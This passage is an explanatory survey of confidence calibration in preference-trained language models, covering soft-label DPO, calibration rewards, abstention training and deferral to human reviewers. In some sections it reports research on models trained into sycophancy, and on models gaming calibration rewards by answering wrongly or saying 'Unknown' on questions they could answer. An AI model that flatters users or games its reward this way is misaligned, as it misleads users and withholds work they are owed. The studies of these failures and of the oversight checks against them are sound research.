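Matching is less useful when the model has to give one person one answer. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer summary A and the model doesn't know which kind of user is asking. If it always writes A, 80 per cent of users get the summary they prefer. If it writes A 80 per cent of the time, only 68 per cent do (0.8² + 0.2²).

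Even for matters of taste, the formula matches preferences between wordings, not between opinions. Suppose people are evenly divided between tea and coffee, and the model has three equally good ways to suggest tea but only one to suggest coffee. All four responses have the same reward, so a matching policy suggests tea 75 per cent of the time.

### Better preference estimates but worse text

A study of soft labels shows that better preference estimates don't always come with better text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares three losses on pairs where each label t is an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response. Plain DPO rounds t to 1. Smoothed DPO uses t as its target, so its smoothing rate varies from pair to pair. The paper's own method, geometric averaging, uses the loss

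−log σ((2t − 1)m)

The method replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric mean of the two responses' probabilities, π(A)ᵗ π(B)¹⁻ᵗ, and swaps the exponents for the loser. It does the same for the reference model and ignores the normalizing constants. This multiplies the margin by 2t − 1, which is 0.9 when the label t is 0.95 and 0.1 when it is 0.55. A tied pair (t = 0.5) therefore has no influence on training, whereas smoothed DPO pulls its margin back to zero.

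Smoothed DPO is the only one of the three losses with the right optimum for reward confidence, σ(m) = t. Geometric averaging pushes the margin up without limit for any label above 0.5, as plain DPO does, but more slowly on close pairs.

The paper illustrates the drawback of an accurate fit with a simulated choice among 100 actions whose reward rises linearly. The 500,000 training examples cluster around the 20th and 70th actions. Each loss is used to learn a reward r, and the policy weights each action by its frequency in the data times exp(r). Smoothed DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most probable action had a low reward. The other two losses moved probability to high-reward actions.

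The formula for the policy's odds explains this result. If the worse of two actions is ten times as common in the data as the better one, and 80 per cent of people prefer the better one, then a policy trained on a calibrated reward with β = 1 has odds of 4 to 10 of choosing the better action over the worse. If the policy always takes its most probable action, it will choose the worse one.

The experiments with language models gave similar results. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the larger PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels. One dataset, Plasma Plan, contains step-by-step plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a film. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, which was also the judge, preferred the trained model's text to its own.

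| Dataset | No preference training | Plain DPO | Smoothed DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.20% | 16.90% | 17.20% | 19.30% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 62.60% | 86.21% | 83.28% | 88.90% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 62.76% | 75.40% | 74.97% | 77.70% |
| Plasma Plan | 47.74% | 83.16% | 75.96% | 85.48% |
| Plasma Plan, only labels below 0.8 | 47.74% | 84.79% | 68.64% | 86.88% |

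Smoothed DPO fell furthest behind the other methods on Plasma Plan, where most labels were moderate. It won 35.66 per cent of comparisons against plans written by GPT-4, while plain DPO won 66.20 per cent and geometric averaging won 72.36 per cent.

Yet smoothed DPO was the best of the three at predicting which plan the AI rater would prefer, with the highest average accuracy over three kinds of pair. Plain DPO correctly ranked 94.0 per cent of pairs like those in training, but only 61.6 per cent of pairs that included a GPT-4 plan and 66.3 per cent of those with a GPT-3.5 plan. The paper doesn't report ECE, and an AI model produced all the labels, so these results don't show whether smoothed DPO's probabilities matched human votes.

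The simulated example may not explain the language models' results. It corresponds to β = 1, but plain DPO worked best on Plasma Plan at β = 0.1. If smoothed DPO used a similar value, a calibrated margin for an 80 per cent preference would multiply the reference model's odds by a million, which should outweigh most differences between its probabilities for the two responses. The paper also reports that plain DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, and argues that this improves open-ended writing by moving the model towards new text. Smoothed DPO lowers these probabilities less, which could be why its text improved less.

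### Calibration on factual questions after alignment

On factual questions, policy confidence concerns a different event, namely whether the model's answer is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four answer letters.

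On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised the ECE from 6.2 to 19.3. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use raised the ECE further, to 22.0. Instruction tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which can cause overconfidence by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from preference training.

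*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which shares its lead author with the preference-matching paper, attributes poor calibration to preference collapse, in which training on preference pairs teaches a model to concentrate its probability on one response. It argues that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, for example by training the same model with several values of β.

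Alignment doesn't always have this effect, either. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose four poorly calibrated models. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tulu because the official version's calibration was decent.

To fix this, they train the policy further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the loss −log π(correct letter). This is the log loss, a strictly proper score, now applied to which answer is correct. The table shows the ECE on new questions from the same three sources. Label smoothing here apparently means smoothing the correct answers during the extra training, not the preference labels.

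| Model | After alignment | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.53 | 11.26 | 18.98 | 2.39 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.22 | 5.98 | 12.21 | 3.79 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55 | 6.65 | 10.10 | 5.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10 | 8.02 | 18.74 | 6.51 |

Before the extra training, the models' ECE ranged from 14.22 to 20.10. The training cut it to between 2.39 and 6.51, and accuracy rose slightly. The training did not consistently harm the models' other answers. GPT-4 preferred the retrained models' answers to the original models' answers in 46 to 62 per cent of comparisons.

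Temperature scaling does better in some other comparisons. On the original sources, it had the lower error on all four models when Xiao and colleagues checked the probability of each answer letter separately, instead of only the top choice. For Olmo, this error was 3.6 after scaling and 8.0 after the extra training. Results were mixed on ARC-Challenge, a science test that was not part of the extra training. Ordinary ECE there was much lower after the extra training for Olmo and Mistral, almost level for Llama, and lower after temperature scaling for Vicuna (2.2, compared with 3.3). The extra training also gave the lower per-letter error on ARC-Challenge for every model except Vicuna.

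A second version of the method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raised Llama's accuracy from 62 to 83 per cent on the original sources, but only from 78 to 80 per cent on ARC-Challenge. To limit overconfidence, the method groups questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy of each group and moves the top answer's probability towards it. Llama's ECE was 9.0 with this version, worse than with the simpler one.

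Xiao and colleagues also trained on the calibration term alone. The ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25 per cent, which is what random guessing achieves with four options.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

A user can ask a model how confident it is instead of reading its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the reply depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of a conversation, then asked for the model's confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a percentage, and a phrase such as "somewhat high".

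When the answer appeared to come from the assistant, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how the model was asked, and the ECE was 10 to 26 points higher. The four options for a question exclude one another, so their confidences should add up to 100 per cent, but the average totals were 198 to 315 per cent for the assistant's answers and 135 to 243 per cent for the user's. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed the same bias.

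This suggests presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. Doing so reduces overconfidence without retraining, though the totals above show that much remains. The experiment also differs from normal use, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn, including answers the model wouldn't have chosen.

Models can also learn to agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training for this behaviour harms calibration. The training rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain.

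Despite the paper's title, the ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 9.7 to 10.3, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak, since the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts beforehand. Sahoo then recalibrated the models by fitting a matrix instead of a single temperature, which lowered the ECE to 4.2 for the sycophantic model and 6.0 for the original. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that sycophancy training does lasting damage to calibration, though training with a stronger reward might.

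### Rewarding the stated confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state an honest confidence. Reasoning models often learn by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so there is no incentive to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

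reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong

They call the method RLCR. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

As with any Brier score, the best confidence is q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that this answer is correct.

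Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would be uncertain about the answers. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward on these questions and six other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
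|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets its ECE of 21 was the lowest, but still too high to rely on the stated confidence. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, so it roughly doubles the computation.

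RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA rose to 9. Adding the analysis to a model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE from 37 to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The policy's own probabilities were badly calibrated in this experiment but still informative. For the model trained only for correctness, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 36 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning before the answer, because the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one. A correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for RLCR's stated confidence and 50 per cent, which is chance, for the stated confidence of the model trained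 only for correctness. Rescaling the token probabilities might therefore have fixed much of the problem. On mathematics questions, the token probabilities were barely better than chance, at 52 per cent, so no rescaling could help there.

RLCR needs answers that a program can check, so it can't replace preference labels for summaries or advice. In principle, though, the same score could train a model to state how likely people are to prefer a response, using individual votes as the outcomes.

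### Why a calibration reward can make a model give up

If the reward is the Brier score alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns as much as a certainly correct one with a confidence of 1. When the model isn't sure of the answer, a deliberately wrong one has a higher expected reward than its best guess.

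Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this. The table shows the expected reward for a model that states its true chance of being correct.

| Chance of being correct | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

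Wherever an entry is negative, the model would get a higher reward by giving a useless answer with a confidence of 0. This happens when its chance of being correct is below 0.5 with twice the Brier score, or below 0.65 with the log score.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows which rewards avoid the problem. The score must be proper, and at a confidence near zero a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets the second condition, because both answers earn 0 at a confidence of 0. Doubling its Brier penalty violates the condition, because a correct answer then earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0.

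They then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed. Questions are harder when more of the relevant paragraphs are missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
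| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results closely match the theory. The log score did more harm than twice the Brier score, and both did proportionally more harm on harder questions. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which may be sensible when the evidence is missing, but they also did so on questions that they could often have answered.

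The damage varied between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the log score and twice the Brier score both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, which contains easier problems, twice the Brier score had almost no effect, and the log score lowered accuracy on the hardest problems only from 32.3 to 27.5 per cent. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will learn to give up because doing so increases its reward. An average over all questions could hide the problem if gains on easy questions offset losses on hard ones.

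A reward that meets both conditions can still work badly in practice. One such reward, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, lowered accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53.1 to 33.1 per cent. The conditions remove the incentive to answer wrongly but don't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

Designers can also choose among the safe rewards according to which kind of error they want to penalise more. The Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while other proper scores penalise one more than the other. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, including some with Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models, the trained models' errors shifted in the expected direction. Models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident.

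## Can smoothed confidence decide when to abstain or ask a human?

Suppose a system chooses between two responses on a user's behalf but can ask the user first. A wrong choice has a loss of 1 and a question has a loss of 0.1. If the system's confidence in its choice is c, choosing without asking has an average loss of 1 − c, so the system should ask whenever 1 − c is more than 0.1, which means whenever c is below 0.9. In general, the confidence threshold is 1 − (loss from asking / loss from an error). Engineers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper.

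The rule assumes that the check gives the right answer. If the system asks a reviewer whose choice matches the user's only 95 per cent of the time, the total expected loss from a check is 0.15, and the threshold falls to 0.85.

### Moving the threshold

Smoothing changes the confidence that the system compares with the threshold. If a model learns from many error-free votes with s = 0.1, its confidence settles at 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the true preference.

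| True preference | Best decision | Smoothed confidence | Decision at 0.9 | Decision at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Accept | 0.892 | Ask | Accept |
| 0.92 | Accept | 0.836 | Ask | Accept |
| 0.85 | Ask | 0.780 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.60 | Ask | 0.580 | Ask | Ask |

For the pair at 0.92, accepting would have an expected loss of 0.08, which is 0.02 less than the loss from asking. At a threshold of 0.95, the system would ask about every pair, because even a unanimous preference gives a smoothed confidence of only 0.9.

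Moving the threshold from t to s + (1 − 2s)t solves both problems. With s = 0.1, 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.95 becomes 0.86. This works because ideal smoothing keeps the pairs in the same order.

Overconfidence causes the opposite mistake. In the earlier example of answers that cite a source, a plain DPO model that had memorised its labels gave new pairs a probability of 0.97 when the correct probability was 0.80. A system using that model would accept its choice, with an average penalty of 0.2, instead of asking a human, with a penalty of 0.1. A higher threshold could prevent this too, as long as more doubtful pairs still had lower confidence.

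### Risk and coverage

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that corrections that preserve the order of the pairs, such as temperature scaling, can't reduce ranking mistakes. It also argues that these mistakes are the main obstacle for language models that abstain, since larger models and more data reduce the other sources of error.

Selective classification is the study of models that may reject some cases. Coverage is the share of cases the model accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Suppose two models each judge 80 of 100 pairs correctly. Among the 50 pairs on which each is most confident, the first makes one mistake and the second makes eight. At 50 per cent coverage, their risks are 2 and 16 per cent, although their overall accuracy is the same. A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage, and a smaller area under the curve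 is better.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good curve, since a forecast that gives every pair the same confidence can be calibrated but can't be used to choose which pairs to accept. Raising every true probability to the power of 1,000 would ruin calibration but leave the curve unchanged, because the pairs would stay in the same order.

### Smoothing and rejection in image models

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested whether smoothing affects this ranking. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet photographs and a third on Cityscapes, where the task is to label each pixel of a street scene. They varied only the smoothing rate within each comparison.

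Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks had to answer every case. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the plain ones, and stronger smoothing made their results worse still. When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1 per cent error on ImageNet, the coverage of every smoothed model fell almost to zero. In one Cityscapes scene, both networks labelled part of a pavement as road, the plain one with low confidence and the smoothed one with very high confidence.

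They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. The networks had not trained on these sketches. The table covers the 10 per cent of images on which each network was most confident. The smoothing rate α follows the image-classification convention.

| Smoothing rate α | ResNet-50, wrong photographs | ResNet-50, wrong sketches | ResNet-50, risk | ViT-S-16, risk |
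|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Most of ResNet-50's additional errors came from sketches. This matters for oversight, because a system most needs to recognise its mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the two losses. A network's confidence depends mainly on its largest logit. Compared with the plain loss, smoothing pushes this logit down with an extra force of

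α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong and K is the number of classes. The force is strongest on predictions that are probably right. Smoothing therefore lowers the confidence of correct predictions more than that of errors, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Measurements on test images fit this account. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had larger top logits on its errors than on its correct predictions, while the plain network showed little difference. The smoothed network's top logit therefore provided information about errors beyond its confidence.

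A repair called logit normalisation uses that information. It subtracts the mean from the logits, divides the largest one by a measure of their overall size, and ranks predictions by the result. This brought the smoothed networks close to the plain ones, on which it had little effect.

### The same argument with two responses

For a preference pair, let q be the share of votes for the response that the model favours, and m the margin in its favour. The gradient of the plain loss with respect to m is σ(m) − q, and that of the smoothed loss is σ(m) − s − (1 − 2s)q. The difference is

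s(2q − 1)

With s = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward force of 0.08 on the margin when 90 per cent of voters agree with the model, and 0.02 when 60 per cent do. When only 30 per cent agree, it adds an upward force of 0.04, so the model corrects its mistake more slowly.

Smoothing does not by itself reverse the ranking of pairs by confidence. Suppose the model gives its preferred response a probability of 0.82 in two pairs, where the true preference shares are 0.9 and 0.6. The plain loss raises the first margin at a rate of 0.08 and lowers the second at 0.22, so the margins separate at 0.30. With smoothing, the first margin does not change and the second falls at 0.24. The margins still separate in the right direction, but 20 per cent more slowly.

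The same calculation applies to images. The gradient argument shows that smoothing weakens the signal that ranks predictions, but the ranking gets worse only if other influences on the margins do not weaken too. One such influence might be a feature that misleads the model on unfamiliar inputs, which would fit the many errors on sketches.

The repair does not work for pairs. If two logits differ by a margin m, subtracting their mean leaves m/2 and −m/2. Dividing the larger by the norm of both gives the same number for every pair, so the result cannot be used to rank them. A preference model damaged in this way would need another source of information about its errors.

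Xia and colleagues also ran small two-class experiments. They trained one plain and one smoothed network to judge whether film reviews were positive. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but had a worse risk-coverage curve, with more errors at high confidence. Smoothed models also had worse curves on two customer datasets, one from a bank and one from online shops, though the effect was smaller.

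These results support the argument only weakly. The smoothing rate was α = 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3. This is equivalent to s = 0.3, three times the rate common in preference training. Xia and colleagues also warn that the customer-data curves are based on few errors and could vary between training runs.

None of the preference-training studies described so far compares risk-coverage curves with and without smoothing, so the claim that smoothing would harm deferral in preference models is an inference. Smoothing could even improve deferral where an unsmoothed model would memorise many wrong labels. The experiment proposed earlier would settle this if researchers also plotted the curves.

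### Disagreement or lack of data

An implied preference probability of 0.5 can mean that people are evenly divided, or that the model was trained on too few similar pairs to predict what people prefer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and more training data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

A single probability can't distinguish lack of data from disagreement among annotators, but several models trained on the same data sometimes can. The appendix of *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition, in which the variance of a vote is the sum of two terms. The variance of the models' probabilities measures lack of data, and the average of p(1 − p) across the models measures disagreement among annotators. The table applies this decomposition to ten models.

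| Probabilities from ten models | Average | Lack of data | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

In the first case, a reviewer's vote matches the user's only half of the time. Asking a reviewer would add a penalty of 0.1 and leave the risk of error at 0.5, so it would be better to ask the user directly or treat the responses as equally good. In the second case, every model predicts that people nearly agree, but half of the models are wrong about which response people prefer. One reviewer's vote would probably settle that.

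Uniform smoothing moves both kinds of doubtful pair towards 0.5 using the same formula, so it adds no information about which kind of doubt applies to a pair.

### Bounds around a preference probability

*RewardUQ* compares reward models that give each response a reward r and an uncertainty u. The reward lies between r − ku and r + ku, where k sets the width. The highest plausible probability that A beats B comes from the top of A's range and the bottom of B's. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, both uncertainties are 0.25, and k is 2. The margin lies between 0 and 2, so the preference probability lies between 0.50 and 0.88, with a central estimate of 0.73. A cautious system would accept a judgement only if the lower bound on this probability reached the system's threshold.

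The framework covers four ways to estimate u:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, each of which turns a language model's internal summary of the text into a reward. The spread of the 20 rewards gives the uncertainty.
- An ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the whole language model.
- Dropout in a DPO model. The method switches off random parts of the last layer 20 times and calculates the implied reward each time.
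- A single linear layer with a probability distribution over its weights. The uncertainty is larger for responses whose features were rare in training.

Preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so two reward models in an ensemble can agree on every comparison and still give very different rewards. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to the ensembles' loss that keeps rewards close to zero, so that differences in these constants do not count as uncertainty.

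The researchers trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, all four methods had an ECE below 10 points. The error of the bounds, which counts only violations, was below 1 point. A violation occurs, for example, when a group of pairs has an average lower bound of 0.7 but the response wins 65 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of models and training data, the bounds' error usually stayed below 4 points, but rose sharply for an ensemble of small networks on a 32-billion-parameter model.

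Bounds of 0 and 1 would never be wrong, so a low bound error is not enough by itself. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the two rewards' ranges do not overlap and checks whether the model is right in those cases. No method was consistently best by this standard. The starting model mattered more than the method, and models already trained as reward models did better. But ranges that do not overlap show only that the lower bound is above 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter.

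### Asking a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the distinction between the two kinds of doubt to decide when to call a slower, more expensive AI judge. Their preference model reads both responses together and calculates a margin, then divides it by a factor u, which starts at 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the training data.

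Two pairs can therefore have the same probability for different reasons. A margin of 1 with u = 1 gives σ(1) = 0.73, and so does a margin of 2 with u = 2. The first pair is familiar, so its moderate probability reflects disagreement between people. The second pair is unfamiliar, and the method sends only that one to the judge, because a better judge can't remove real disagreement.

Pairs with a higher uncertainty u were more often wrong on two benchmarks, and u was higher on the benchmarks than on data like the training set. A strong judge can help a lot on such pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small changes in content despite differences in style, a leading reward model was right 46.6 per cent of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 78.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that sending the uncertain pairs to the judge gave higher accuracy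 and better trained policies than sending the same number of pairs at random. Sending the pairs with the smallest margins would be a harder baseline to beat than random choice.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A system can also choose its threshold without assuming that its confidence is calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for AI judges that compare two responses. The user sets a maximum rate of disagreement with the human majority and a maximum chance of exceeding that rate, for example 10 per cent for each.

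The procedure needs a few hundred comparisons with human labels. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons it accepts. It uses this count to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the maximum.

The bound makes the procedure stricter when data are scarce. Under a 10 per cent limit on disagreement, a judge that accepts 100 of the labelled comparisons may disagree with people on at most five. If it never disagrees, 22 accepted comparisons are enough to meet that limit, but a 1 per cent limit requires 230.

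Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a target of 90 per cent agreement. Their cascade starts with Mistral-7B and moves to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, whenever the current judge's confidence is too low. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
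| Cascade, confidence of at least 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Taking a confidence of 0.9 at face value failed in more than half of the runs with GPT-4 and in every run with the cascade. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate without a safety margin was not much better.

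The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, including a smoothed one. If smoothing only compresses the scale, the procedure finds a lower threshold and accepts the same comparisons. If smoothing damages the ranking, the guarantee still holds, but the judge has to pass more cases on.

Better confidence therefore means less work for people. Jung and colleagues improve it by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the resulting probabilities. On chat responses, this lowered GPT-4's ECE from 21.7 to 9.5. Much of the gain may come from averaging several prompts, since using examples with randomly assigned labels also lowered ECE, to 11.3.

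The guarantee holds on average over accepted comparisons, not for each one, and only for comparisons like those in the labelled set. It also covers only agreement with the majority, so a user in the minority may still get the wrong response. Jung and colleagues found that their judges tended to abstain on comparisons that people considered subjective. One more reviewer's vote may not settle which response is better in those cases.

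### Training a model to abstain

On factual questions, the language model itself can decline to answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this from policy refusals, which don't depend on confidence. He also notes that common benchmarks give no credit for declining, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that declines.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, change this incentive during training. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its expected reward is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

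p > λ/(1 + λ)

A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Yet 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never abstained even when the prompt stated penalties of up to 100.

Training had a much larger effect. The table shows a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
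| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 10 avoided about nine errors per 100 problems but lost about 26 correct answers. This is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The average reward is then 0.35, compared with −0.25 for the model that always answers. If errors carry no extra penalty, the model that always answers is clearly better.

Mohamadi and colleagues also found that too large a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles early in training, but this fell to about 10 per cent later.

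Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer an explanation for such swings. If the reward is r for a correct answer and b for abstaining, training initially favours answering only if the model's success rate is above b/r. Below that threshold, the model abstains more and more, which leaves it fewer attempts to learn from. It can still recover if its success rate passes the threshold before it stops attempting answers. In their experiments, which included abstention on school mathematics, no run that started above the threshold collapsed, and some that started slightly below it recovered. A penalty of 20 is equivalent to r = 21 and b = 20, so the model would need a success rate above 95 per cent from early on. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for attempts and reducing it once the model has improved.

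Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a penalty of 1 for wrong answers fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question. They raise the value of abstaining from 0 to 1 − 2p when p, the success rate among sampled attempts, is low, and reduce it when p is high. But answering has an expected value of 2p − 1, so abstaining is still better only when p is below 0.5. The change strengthens the incentives without moving the threshold. It improved a combined measure of abstention quality on 17 of 31 datasets, in single training runs, which is close to what chance would produce.

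### Learning which answers to release

A filter separate from the policy can handle abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with two such filters on Qwen3-14B. One filter asks the original model whether its answer is true and calibrates the resulting probability. The other, a learned selector, uses extra weights trained to predict whether answers are correct, and its predictions are calibrated in the same way. Both release an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct is above the threshold.

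The tested changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains across three runs, but the selector did better. The table shows coverage and risk on trivia questions and on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions that neither filter was trained on.

| Dataset | Threshold | Highest risk worth accepting | Calibrated filter: coverage, risk | Learned selector: coverage, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
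| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 35% | 40.2%, 23.0% | 41%, 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 15% | 0.1%, 0% | 20.9%, 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 35% | 21.2%, 63.2% | 14.7%, 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 15% | 0.2%, 100% | 4.3%, 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, calibrating the original model's probability cut its Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but did not change how it ranked answers. A correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 77.9 per cent of the time both before and after calibration. The selector raised this to 85.2 per cent, so it could release many answers at a threshold of 0.85, while the calibrated filter released only two out of 2,000.

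On NQ-Open, the selector's risk was far above the limit at both thresholds, so abstaining every time would have scored better. Grading errors may explain part of this, because the automatic grader compared answers with a fixed list, and a partial review found valid answers that it had marked wrong. With those corrected, the selector's average score was still slightly below zero.

### Checks for a system that defers

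To check calibration, an overseer needs human votes that were not used to train the model or choose the threshold. Calibration matters most near that threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the overseer should check whether people choose the higher-scored response 90 per cent of the time on pairs where the model's confidence is about 0.9. With one vote on each of 900 such pairs, the standard error is one percentage point. For a smoothed model, the overseer should check pairs near the adjusted threshold instead.

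Some pairs, particularly those the system passes to people, need votes from at least two reviewers. If the reviewers agree on 90 per cent of these pairs, most of the pairs are clear to people and the model lacks data. If they agree on only half, people are divided, and further reviews will add little.

Risk-coverage curves show whether a smoothed model is worth using for deferral. The overseer should compare the smoothed model with a plain one at the same coverage, because a comparison at the same confidence threshold would mostly reflect their difference in scale. Disagreement among voters limits how low either curve can go. If 8 per cent of voters dissent on even the clearest pairs, no model can have a risk below 8 per cent against individual votes.

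People also need to check a random sample of the judgements the system accepts. Otherwise they see only the doubtful cases and miss its confident mistakes. Such mistakes can become more common after further training, because a policy that learns from a reward model will produce more of the responses the reward model overrates.

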